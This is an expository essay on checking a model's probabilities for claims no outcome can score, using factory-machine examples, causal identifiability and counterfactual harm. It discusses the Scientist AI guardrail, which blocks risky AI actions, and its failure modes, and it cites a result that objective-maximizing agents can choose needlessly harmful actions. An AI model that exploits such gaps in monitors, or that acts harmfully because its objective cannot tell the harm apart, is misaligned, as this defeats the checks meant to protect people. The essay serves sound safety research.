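# Checking a model's probabilities for hypotheses that are never observed

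## What it means to check a probability that no outcome will score

Large language models will now produce a probability for almost any claim a person types in. The usual way to judge these probabilities is to wait and see what happens. For some claims, though, nothing that happens later will reveal the answer. Examples include whether a causal theory is true, what somebody intended, and whether an action that nobody took would have hurt anyone. There are still ways to check probabilities for these claims, but each answers a narrower question than whether the probability is right.

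### How outcomes score a forecast

*The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language essay by the Montreal non-profit LawZero, gives an example in which a model receives the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs a probability of 0.05. On 2 January 2030, anyone can look up the weather record. Rain on that day is an observable, a quantity whose value somebody records, now or later, and can compare with a prediction.

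One wet day would not refute a 5% forecast of rain, so forecasters check their forecasts over many days. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% forecast. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who forecasts the yearly average every day will pass it without showing which days are more likely to be wet.

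Statisticians therefore use proper scoring rules, which are scores whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the correct probability. A common one is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the reported probability q and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. If the correct probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

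If an event has probability p and a forecaster reports q, the expected squared-error penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q = p, so reporting any number other than p raises the expected penalty. For example, when the chance of rain is 0.3, a forecaster who reports 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.21, and one who reports 0.5 expects 0.25.

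LawZero's essay also mentions the statement "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Hospital files record who smoked and who fell ill, but the causal claim is a latent hypothesis, meaning a claim about the world whose truth appears nowhere in the data. Its probability can't be given a Brier score, because that requires a 1 or a 0 for whether the claim is true, and nobody has one. Pooling many theories does not help either, since checking whether 30% of the theories rated at 30% are true would require a list of the true ones.

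Scientists settled the question of smoking by weighing many records against each other, not by observing the answer directly. A model's probability should summarize the same sort of reasoning. An examiner could mark a model against the textbook consensus, but this would measure agreement with textbooks and would be no use for theories still in dispute. An examiner could also score the predictions about patients that a theory implies. This is worth doing, though rival theories may imply the same predictions.

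### A machine that nobody opens

What remains checkable is the reasoning from evidence to probability, and a very small example shows how.

A factory machine is either faulty or working. Before seeing any evidence, an engineer puts the probability of a fault at 0.10, which is the prior. The machine has an alarm that goes off with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is working. These two numbers give the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. The alarm goes off, but nobody ever opens the machine to find out whether it is faulty.

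Bayes' rule says to multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and then divide by the total:

- faulty: 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08
- sound: 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18
- probability of a fault after the alarm: 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31

The result is the exact posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives from a stated prior, a stated likelihood and the data. An examiner can mark a model's answer against it even though no one will ever observe the fault. A model that receives these same numbers should report 0.31, and a report of 0.60 is a mistake whether or not the machine has the fault.

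Posterior fidelity is how closely a model's reported probabilities match the exact posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether language models can do Bayesian inference, measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical.

Suppose the engineer's prior was wrong, and only one machine in a hundred is faulty. Out of 10,000 machines, 100 are faulty, and 80 of those set off the alarm. The other 9,900 work properly, but 1,980 of them also set it off. So 80 of the 2,060 alarms come from faulty machines, and the well-founded probability of a fault after one alarm is about 0.04. The exact posterior of 0.31 was calculated correctly, but it is far too high for this factory because the prior was wrong. Posterior adequacy is how well the exact posterior, given its prior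 and assumptions, matches the world.

Suppose a model reports 0.05. Its report misses the exact posterior by 0.26, which is poor fidelity, but is within about 0.01 of the well-founded answer. If someone opened every machine whose alarm had sounded, this model's average Brier penalty would be about 0.04, against 0.11 for a model that faithfully reported 0.31. A model can have either fidelity or adequacy without the other, so testing one does not test the other.

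The unfaithful model may have used a lower prior than the one it was given, perhaps because its training text mentioned that such machines rarely fail, or it may answer 0.05 to everything. We can separate these explanations by also asking for the probability of a fault in a machine whose alarm stayed silent. A model that had applied Bayes' rule with a prior low enough to yield 0.05 after an alarm would now answer about 0.003. A model that repeats 0.05 did not use the alarm, and its first answer was near the truth by luck. One reason to care about fidelity even when the stated prior is doubtful is that a faithful answer changes with the evidence in a known way, so anyone who learns a better base rate can correct it.

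The likelihood can also be wrong. If the alarm sounds twice and the engineer treats the two alarms as independent, the exact posterior rises from 0.31 to 0.64. But if the second alarm is the same stuck sensor going off again, it adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.31. This is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed prior or likelihood and the process that produced the real data. Comparing the model's report with the exact posterior can't reveal it, because both rest on the same assumptions.

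All this assumes that "faulty" has the same meaning in the model as it does for the engineer. That seems safe enough for a sentence about a machine, but for sentences about harm or intention, whether the meanings match is a separate question. A model could pass on fidelity and adequacy while giving a probability for something other than what the user asked about.

### The Scientist AI proposal

These distinctions matter more because people plan to act on such probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that many proposals for safer AI systems rely on calibrated probabilistic judgment, and gives Scientist AI as a prominent example. In February 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, set out the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, arguing for systems that explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio founded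 LawZero that June to develop such a system.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest technical account. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x, both in ordinary language, and returns a probability that y is true given x. The target for that probability is a Bayesian posterior, written P_n(y | x), obtained by conditioning a prior over causal models of the world on a fixed dataset of n records. The prior might, for instance, favor models with short descriptions. The designers want a training objective with exactly one minimum, at P_n, which means they are training for fidelity in the sense used in the machine example.

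The dataset records direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else only as something somebody said. The paper's example is a line from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset includes the observation that the society wrote this, but the claim itself is a latent hypothesis, and the Predictor has to give it a probability based on everything else in the data. Most of what a user would want to ask about is also latent.

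The designers also want to use the Predictor as a guardrail, a check that blocks risky outputs or actions. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates the probability of a designated harm if it answers and if it stays silent. The estimate for answering is 30%, which is far too high for a toxin, so the system withholds the answer, and nobody will find out whether the 30% was right.

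All of this is still a design. Bengio and colleagues state what the data pipeline must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. According to *How to keep AI in check?* in the Canadian magazine Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Their first job would be to estimate the risk of harm from actions by other companies' AI systems and block those above a threshold.

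### A right answer about an unobservable claim

Bengio and colleagues count as observable anything that could in principle be deduced from direct observations, which is broader than the everyday sense. They still class agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and generally we can at best infer a probability for these. Much of the case Bengio and colleagues make for accuracy depends on their point that even when y is unobservable, "the posterior probability of y is below b" is a determinate mathematical claim, because the dataset, the prior and the rules of probability determine whether it is true.

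The machine is either faulty or not, and nobody will ever learn which. But anyone can confirm by hand that the posterior probability of a fault is below 0.35, and that it would be false to say it is below 0.30. Both claims are about what follows from the prior of 0.10, the alarm rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and the one alarm, rather than about the inside of the machine.

Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) applied the same approach to harm. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of making a model's answers reflect what it has worked out internally.) Future harm is uncertain, so a guarantee about a system's confident true-or-false answers does not directly cover it. One can instead ask whether the posterior probability of the harm lies between 0.9 and 0.95. That question has a yes-or-no answer, which could be found with enough computation.

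Given this remark, a reported probability for an unobservable claim can be wrong and is not just a matter of taste. Its error is the gap between the report and the posterior, which is a definite quantity even if nobody knows its size. A bound on this error can also guide decisions. Suppose a guardrail must establish that a posterior probability is below 0.35, and the Predictor reports 0.31. If the error is very probably at most 0.02, the posterior is very probably at most 0.33, which meets the condition. If the error could be 0.05, the posterior might be 0.36, and the guardrail should not rely on the report. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of conservative margin.

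Someone still has to supply the bound on the error, which is difficult when the exact posterior takes too much computation. The machine has one hidden yes-or-no fact, so its posterior takes two multiplications. With 20 hidden facts that interact, a direct calculation has to add up about a million combinations, and with 300 there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Problems with a convenient structure allow shortcuts. A problem is tractable if the available resources suffice to compute the exact posterior. The Scientist AI target is far from tractable, since its hypotheses are causal models written as programs of unrestricted length. Bengio and colleagues call P_n an "idealized intractable target in general" and leave it to future work to quantify the uncertainty that limited computation causes. They assume without proof that training brings the Predictor close to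 P_n on the questions it will meet in use. Their result on epistemic caution, meaning that the Predictor is rarely confident where the posterior is not, depends on that assumption. So the statement about the posterior is true or false, roughly as a remote digit of π has a definite value, but that doesn't mean anyone can work out which.

Whether the probability is below b also has a definite answer only if the prior is fully specified. "Favor short descriptions" doesn't fully specify a prior, because a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Two teams that chose different languages could get different posteriors from the same data, and each team's answer would be correct for its own prior.

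A correct statement about the posterior can mislead anyone who takes it for a statement about the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the data are too few, the prior is bad or the assumed models do not fit. Their safety theorem uses the posterior itself to measure danger, so it would miss a hazard that the posterior fails to recognize. They write that whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards is a "separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". Suppose the engineer, whose prior is 0.10, works in a factory where half the machines are faulty. The engineer can still correctly say that the posterior probability of a fault is below 0.35, but an operator who relies on that statement to keep the machine running after the alarm is running a machine with an 80% chance of being faulty.

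## What data can and cannot settle about a hidden hypothesis

More evidence often makes up for a bad prior. The factory alarm is four times as likely to sound for a faulty machine as for a working one, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by four. After ten alarms, an engineer who started at 0.10 and a colleague who started at 0.01 would both put the probability of a fault above 0.999.

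The repair works only because the two hypotheses give the alarm different probabilities. Write H₁ and H₂ for any two hypotheses and D for the data. Dividing Bayes' rule for H₁ by Bayes' rule for H₂ gives

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)].

If every possible dataset has the same probability under H₁ as under H₂, their likelihood ratio is always 1, so no amount of data changes the odds between them. Data can still shift probability between this pair and a third hypothesis, which raises or lowers the probabilities of H₁ and H₂ by the same proportion.

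A hypothesis is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would distinguish it from its rivals. H₁ is not identifiable if H₂ is one of the rivals. The kind of data matters because an experiment can distinguish hypotheses that passive records cannot.

### Heat and vibration

Suppose the factory logs a bearing's temperature X and vibration Y, each as a departure from its usual level, and the two rise and fall together. Heat may loosen the bearing and make it shake, or shaking may heat it through friction. Assume that one of these is true, that nothing else drives both, and that the effect is linear with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise.

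Suppose first that temperature, X, causes vibration, Y. X has variance 1, and Y equals X plus independent noise of variance 1, so Y has variance 2 and its covariance with X is 1. Now suppose that vibration causes temperature. Y has variance 2, and X equals 0.5Y plus independent noise of variance 0.5. X then has variance 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1, as before. The variances and the covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, so both hypotheses give any set of logged readings the same probability.

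Every choice of slope and noise in one direction has a match like this in the other. But the engineer doesn't know the slope in advance, and so needs a prior over slopes and noise levels as well as over directions. The tie is exact if the parameter priors for the two directions imply the same beliefs about the variances and the covariance, in which case they are called score-equivalent. If they don't match, the data will move the odds, but only up to a limit, and the extra confidence will come from what the engineer assumed about slopes. Suppose the prior for "heat causes vibration" puts twice as much density on the true variances and covariance as the prior for the reverse. Odds of 7 to 3 will then approach 14 to 3, or a probability of 0.82.

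With score-equivalent priors, an engineer who gives heat a 0.7 chance of being the cause will still give it 0.7 after a million readings. Forecasts of further readings can't show whether 0.7 was sensible either. If w is the probability that heat is the cause, the forecast for the next reading is

w × p(next reading | heat is the cause, D) + (1 − w) × p(next reading | vibration is the cause, D).

The two conditional forecasts are identical, so the overall forecast doesn't depend on w, the model's probability for the hidden hypothesis. Models that set w to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.99 make the same forecasts and get the same score under any scoring rule.

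### Ways to break the tie

The engineer can test the two hypotheses by heating the bearing and measuring its vibration. In a structural causal model, an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and some noise, and an intervention replaces one of those equations with a fixed value. If heat is the cause, setting X to 2 gives vibration readings centered on 2 with variance 1. If vibration is the cause, the readings stay centered on 0 with variance 2. A single vibration reading of 2 would raise the engineer's probability that heat is the cause from 0.7 to about 0.90, and a reading of 0 would lower it to about 0.31.

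The direction also matters to anyone deciding whether to heat the bearing. Suppose vibration above 1 does damage. The forecasts below assume that the log is long enough to determine the slopes and noise levels.

| Reported probability that heat is the cause | Chance of damage if someone sees X at 2 | Chance of damage if someone sets X to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
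| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The three models give the same predictions for everything the log could ever contain but different values for the risk of acting, which a guardrail has to estimate.

Some hypotheses can't be distinguished by any intervention, and this is harmless. Bengio and colleagues give the example of two models, one in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds and one in which its mass in pounds causes its mass in kilograms. Nobody can change one without changing the other, so the choice between the models affects no decision.

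Where experiments are impossible, an added assumption can let observational data distinguish between causal hypotheses. *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) describes linear Gaussian models with equal noise variances as one of the simplest settings in which such data identify the causal structure. In the bearing example, the noise variances are 1 and 1 if heat is the cause, and 2 and 0.5 if vibration is. An engineer who assumes equal variances will therefore become more certain that heat is the cause as data accumulate.

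But the log would look the same if vibration were the cause, with variances of 2 and 0.5, and the engineer would reach the same conclusion with the same certainty. The conclusion also depends on the units. Suppose a new meter reports vibration in a unit twice as large, which halves every reading. Vibration now has variance 0.5, and the account in which it is the cause becomes X = Y plus noise of variance 0.5. This account now has the equal variances, so the same assumption now implies that vibration is the cause.

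Non-Gaussian noise distinguishes the two causal directions in a way that is easier to check. Suppose temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and vibration equals temperature plus independent noise with the same distribution. At any given temperature, the vibration readings span a range of width 2. At a given vibration, the temperatures span a range of width 2 when vibration is 0, but that range shrinks toward a single value as vibration approaches 2. A linear model in which vibration causes temperature, with independent noise, cannot produce this pattern. The engineer can see the changing width in the log, but still has to assume that the relationship is linear and that there is no hidden common cause.

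### Groups of graphs that data cannot separate

With more variables, data can usually rule out some causal graphs while leaving others indistinguishable. If we add a sound reading S to the temperature T and the vibration V, three of the possible graphs are T → V → S, T ← V ← S and T ← V → S. In each, temperature and sound are correlated, but the correlation disappears among readings with the same vibration. In a fourth graph, T → V ← S, temperature and sound are independent overall but correlated among readings with the same vibration.

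A Markov equivalence class is a set of graphs that imply the same independences and conditional independences. The first three graphs above form one class, and the fourth is the only member of another. For linear Gaussian models with unequal noise variances, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues state that observational data identify the graph only up to its equivalence class. Even identifying the class requires faithfulness, the assumption that no effects cancel exactly and produce an independence that the graph does not imply.

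Suppose the true graph is T → V → S, and the engineer gives each of the four graphs a probability of 0.25 and uses score-equivalent parameter priors. As readings accumulate, they drive the fourth graph's probability to zero and raise each of the other three to one third. The even split among those three comes from the prior, and an engineer who had favored one of them would still favor it in the same proportion. Deliberately shaking the machine would distinguish the three, because only sound responds in the first graph, only temperature in the second, and both in the third.

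### When the data leave a range

Many unknowns fall between full identification and a complete tie. Unlimited data would narrow them to a range of values but no further, which econometricians call partial identification. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2016) illustrates this with rounded data. Suppose the factory log records running times in completed hours, and the average entry is 40. The true average lies between 40 and 41, and a longer log would not narrow that range.

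To see what happens to the posterior, let λ be the part that the data determine, here the long-run average entry, and θ the true average. If the probability of the data depends only on λ, then

p(λ, θ | D) = p(λ | D) × p(θ | λ).

As entries accumulate, p(λ | D) concentrates around the correct λ. The other factor, the conditional prior, doesn't depend on D. It describes what the engineer believed in advance about the true average for each possible average entry. The posterior for the true average therefore converges to a fixed distribution between 40 and 41, not to a single value. An engineer with no view about when machines stop might give a 0.5 chance to an average above 40.5, while a colleague who thinks operators stop them just before the hour might give it 0.9. Their probabilities will still differ by the same amount after a million entries.

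San Martín and González (2010) quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's famous 1971 remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1. But he adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is the same as the prior. I think these two positions are compatible, because the posterior can be calculated without difficulty even for those quantities.

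The prior can also link two quantities, so that data about one inform the other. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can make a parameter identifiable when the likelihood alone does not. Anyone who relies on such a result needs to justify the link that the prior assumes.

In a randomized trial with imperfect compliance, much of a posterior's shape can come from the prior. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, divides the patients into compliers, who follow their assignment, never-takers, who refuse the treatment even when assigned to it, and always-takers, who get it even when not assigned to it. The trial can't show how never-takers would have fared with the treatment or how always-takers would have fared without it. With 60% compliers, it can therefore only narrow the treatment's average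 effect on the chance of a good response to an interval of width 0.4, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7 in one of Gustafson's cases.

His prior treats the two missing response rates as independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each rate affects the average in proportion to its group's size, and adding two such evenly spread quantities gives a flat-topped curve with sloping sides. If 5% of patients are always-takers and 35% are never-takers, the posterior probability that the effect exceeds 0.6 is about 0.21. If the shares are 15% and 25%, the interval is the same but the probability is about 0.13. The data therefore influence the curve's shape, but only through what the prior assumes about the missing rates.

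Gustafson then tests whether the shape helps locate the true effect. He draws many sets of true values from the prior and measures how much density each method places on the true effect. A Bayesian who uses only the interval typically places about 15% more density there than someone who cuts the original prior off at the interval's ends. Using the rest of the data adds another 2.4%. These gains are averages over true values drawn from the same prior that the Bayesian uses, so they are not guaranteed if the true values in practice follow a different distribution.

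Choosing a flat prior does not make the analysis neutral. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* (2010) points out that a flat prior over several unknowns can give a posterior that is not flat for one of them. Suppose the data establish only that two unknowns, a and b, satisfy 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 1. A flat prior over the pair then gives a 75% chance that a is below 0.5, because the allowed pairs form a triangle and three quarters of its area lies on that side.

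Reporting the range alongside the probability helps a reader see which part came from the data. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Moon and Schorfheide (2012) recommend reporting an estimate of the range and information about the conditional prior along with the usual Bayesian interval. They show that in large samples the highest-density Bayesian interval leaves out parts of the range that the data allow. In the running-time example, a 90% interval under an even conditional prior would cover only nine tenths of the hour, however long the log is. One can also put the posterior on the range itself, which requires no prior over the points inside it, as *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions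 under which such a posterior converges to the correct range.

### Hidden variables that a network learns

The same problem arises when a neural network learns its own hidden variables. Suppose a program generates pictures from two independent factors, an object's size z₁ and its brightness z₂, and a network is trained only on the pictures. Researchers call a learned representation disentangled if each of its variables corresponds to one factor.

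If the factors z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, so are the mixtures u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. A second program could start from u₁ and u₂, recover the size and brightness from them, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. No number of pictures would reveal which program was running, and a representation that is disentangled for one program would mix the factors of the other. The same construction works for independent factors with other continuous distributions if each factor is first transformed into a standard Gaussian and the transformation is reversed after mixing. Different mixing angles give infinitely many such programs.

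*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello and colleagues, 2018) proves a general theorem of this kind. It shows that learning disentangled representations from unlabeled data is impossible for arbitrary generative models unless the method and the data have some bias toward the right answer. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help. The theorem covers only independent factors, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says a similar result should hold more widely.

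The task still isn't hopeless in practice, because real pictures have structure that the theorem ignores, and according to the commentary, a method may naturally converge on the true factors. But how well the method reproduces the pictures doesn't show whether it has done so. To check that it has recovered size, for example, somebody would have to measure some of the objects, which would make size an observable.

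### What an examiner can still mark

Posterior fidelity, or how closely a reported posterior matches the exact one, can still be tested. If the engineer states a prior of 0.7 for heat as the cause, along with score-equivalent priors for the slopes and noise, the exact posterior is 0.7 whatever the log contains. Reports of 0.5 and 0.99 get the same score on the log, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior is about 0.08 for the first and 0.78 for the second.

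The examiner can also give the model longer and longer logs and check that its answer stays at 0.7. If the answer drifts toward 0.95, the model is treating the strength of a correlation as evidence about its direction.

A good score on observables doesn't show that a model's probability for the causal direction is right. A model could forecast every future reading as well as possible and still assign any probability to heat being the cause. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues describe a score that can detect differences in this probability by testing forecasts of data from interventions the model has not seen. They also find that the usual scores for causal graphs are less suitable when the true graph is not identifiable.

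In training, too, if the objective scored only forecasts of the bearing log, models that give the hypothesis a probability of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.99 would all score equally well, so the objective would not have the single minimum that the Scientist AI design calls for. The prior has to enter training in some other way, for example through simulated cases drawn from it. Bengio and colleagues also require that a growing dataset eventually contain all the information that observable variables provide about the causal model. A dataset can meet this requirement and still leave a question open if the observables provide no information about it.

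### Whether simplicity can settle a tie

Scientists who face two theories with the same predictions prefer the simpler one, and a model can do the same. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would do this by giving a theory exponentially less prior weight as its description gets longer. In the simplest version, a theory that takes L bits to write down gets a prior weight proportional to 2^(−L), so a rival that needs ten more bits starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it.

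Favoring the hypothesis with the shorter description is convincing against some rivals. Suppose someone proposes that smoking harms nobody and that each of a thousand hospitals found the link with lung cancer through a separate coincidence. Describing a thousand coincidences takes far more space than describing one causal effect, in any language people would be likely to choose. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about text. One latent fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain what people wrote about it in many contexts, while a model without that fact has to explain each context separately. They treat this as a premise that needs empirical support.

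There is no such gap in the bearing example, because the two accounts have nearly the same form. If heat is the cause, the slope is 1 and the variances are 1 and 1, which take fewer digits to write than the 0.5, 2 and 0.5 needed if vibration is the cause. But after the new meter halves the vibration readings, the account with vibration as the cause has the slope of 1 and equal variances. A prior that favors fewer digits would therefore switch from heat to vibration as the cause, even though only the meter changed.

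The choice of description language has the same effect more generally. If one language needs 40 bits for "heat causes vibration" and 42 for the reverse, the prior gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.8. A language that swaps the two lengths gives it 0.2. The standard defense of such priors works only when data can tell the hypotheses apart. A program of fixed length can translate between any two general-purpose languages, so changing the language changes description lengths by a limited number of bits, and the evidence eventually outweighs that difference as records accumulate. In a tie, the data never favor either hypothesis, so the effect of the language is permanent.

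Whether shorter descriptions are more often true is an empirical question. Researchers could study it by collecting pairs of causal theories that observational data could not distinguish but an experiment later did, then counting how often the shorter one was correct. A success rate of 80% would be a good reason to favor the shorter theory in similar cases, but the evidence for doing so would come from the experiments.

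When no experiment has settled a tie, an examiner can recompute the exact posterior under several reasonable languages. If the posterior stays near 0.8 in all of them, the choice of language matters little, though the preference for simplicity is still an assumption. If it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, a user should see that range, because a single figure would mostly reflect the designers' choice of language.

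## Whether an action causes harm when harm is never recorded

A guardrail has to estimate whether an action would cause harm, which can mean at least three things. Suppose a program that controls a factory is about to restart a machine whose alarm has sounded. An engineer might ask whether the machine will break down that day if the program restarts it, or whether restarting it makes a breakdown more likely than leaving it alone. If the machine does break down after a restart, its owner might ask whether it would have kept running if the program had left it alone.

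We can score a forecast of the breakdown against what happens, like a forecast of rain, but only for the restarts that go ahead. If a guardrail blocks the riskiest restarts, we never see the outcomes that would have tested its highest forecasts.

To learn whether restarts raise the risk, the engineer needs an experiment. Operators mostly restart machines that are already in trouble, so the log might show breakdowns in 40% of restarted machines and 10% of the others even if restarts did nothing. Tossing a coin to decide whether to restart each machine whose alarm sounds removes this bias. If 30% of the restarted machines in such an experiment break down, against 20% of those left alone, a restart raises the risk by 10 percentage points.

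However large the experiment is, it can't answer the owner's question. A restart might break one machine by straining its motor and save another by clearing a jam, and nobody can observe the same machine on the same day both with and without a restart.

### How many machines the restart harmed

Each machine belongs to one of four groups, depending on what would happen to it with a restart and without one. Here are three ways that 100 machines could divide:

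| What would happen to the machine | Restarts never prevent a breakdown | The two outcomes are independent | Restarts harm as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks down only if restarted (harmed) | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| Breaks down only if left alone (saved) | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Breaks down either way | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Keeps running either way | 70 | 56 | 50 |

In every column, 30 machines break down if all are restarted and 20 if none are, so the experiment can't tell the columns apart. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how far the harmed share can vary:

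max(0, P(bad with action) − P(bad without)) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(P(bad with action), P(good without)).

For the restarts, this gives a range from max(0, 0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1 to min(0.3, 0.8) = 0.3. At least 10 machines in 100 must be harmed to account for the extra breakdowns, and at most 30 can be, because only 30 break down after a restart. Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more assumptions or another kind of data.

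If we assume that the action never prevents a bad outcome, then no machines are saved and the harmed share is exactly 10%. Epidemiologists often make this assumption about exposures such as toxins, but it would be wrong for a factory where restarts sometimes clear jams.

Records of ordinary use can sometimes refute the assumption that restarts never save a machine. Under that assumption, the overall breakdown rate must be between 20% and 30%, whichever machines the operators choose to restart. A rate of 15% among similar machines would show that restarts had saved some of them. A rate of 25% would not settle the question, since it could occur whether or not restarts save machines.

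If a machine broke down after a restart, its owner can consider only the 30 restarted machines that broke down. The restart caused between 10 and 30 of those breakdowns, so the probability that it caused this one is between one third and 1.

Combining an experiment with ordinary records can do much better than this. Tian and Pearl show how with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. The trial implies that if none of these 2,000 patients had taken the drug, 28 would have died. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so no user would have died without the drug, and the drug killed both users who died. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers, as they acknowledge. The argument also leaves out sampling error,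 and it holds only if the trial patients and the patients who chose for themselves come from the same population. Knowing part of the causal graph can also narrow the range, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains.

An observer can't tell from an AI system's behavior where in the range its own estimate lies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even when a system correctly predicts the results of every decision open to it, an observer of its behavior can only bound how much harm of this kind the system expects to cause.

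### Two definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, base their definition on the owner's question. They compare how well off a person is after an action with how well off the same person would have been under a default action, such as no treatment. If utility is a number for how good a result is for that person, then

expected harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action).

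Taking the maximum with zero means that people who gain from the action don't cancel out people who lose.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A risky drug also leaves 80% alive, but it cures all of them and kills the other 20%. Half of those it kills would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of patients, while the mild drug harms nobody. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both drugs raise survival by 30 percentage points. For the mild drug, this is a benefit of 30 minus a harm of 0, and for the risky drug, it is a benefit of 40 minus a harm of 10.

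These drugs would look the same in a trial that recorded only deaths, because 20% of patients die on either drug and 50% die without it. With those rates, Tian and Pearl's bounds put the share of patients harmed between 0% and 20% for both drugs. The figures of 0% and 10% come from the description of how each drug works.

This is a problem for training as well as testing. Richens and colleagues consider objectives that depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, as the usual objectives in machine learning do. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any such objective, some change in the environment can lead an agent that maximizes it to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains. The proof uses pairs of environments that the objective cannot distinguish because their outcome statistics are identical, although the amounts of harm differ.

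Researchers can calculate harm if they assume a causal model. Using a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, Richens and colleagues find that a dose below the most effective one can cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have fared without the drug, which the trials did not measure.

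Scientist AI's guardrail, as Bengio and colleagues define it, withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event by at least a set threshold, compared with giving no prediction. (The log-odds of an event with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) A restart that raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 0.54 to the log-odds, and an experiment could check this number. But if the harmful event is a patient's death, the two drugs lower its log-odds equally, so the guardrail treats them alike. People choose the harmful event in this design, and they could choose "a patient dies who would have survived untreated". The guardrail would then distinguish the drugs, but it would rely on a probability that no trial can determine.

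Comparing an action with its default gives a strange answer when a second threat would have caused the same outcome. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. A simple comparison finds no harm because the refugees would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues say that an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below a default level of utility and worse than an outcome the person would otherwise have had. Their test for causation allows some facts to be held as they actually were. The rebels never attacked, and with that held fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed them, so the bombing harmed them.

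Beckers and colleagues give an example in which the definitions disagree. A self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. Steering into the fence does not harm him compared with doing nothing. It does harm him under the causal definition, if the default is that Bob is uninjured. The collision never happened, and if that is held fixed, he would have been unhurt had the car not hit the fence. Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which excludes a case like this because the alternative was worse. However, Bob says that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him by not alerting him.

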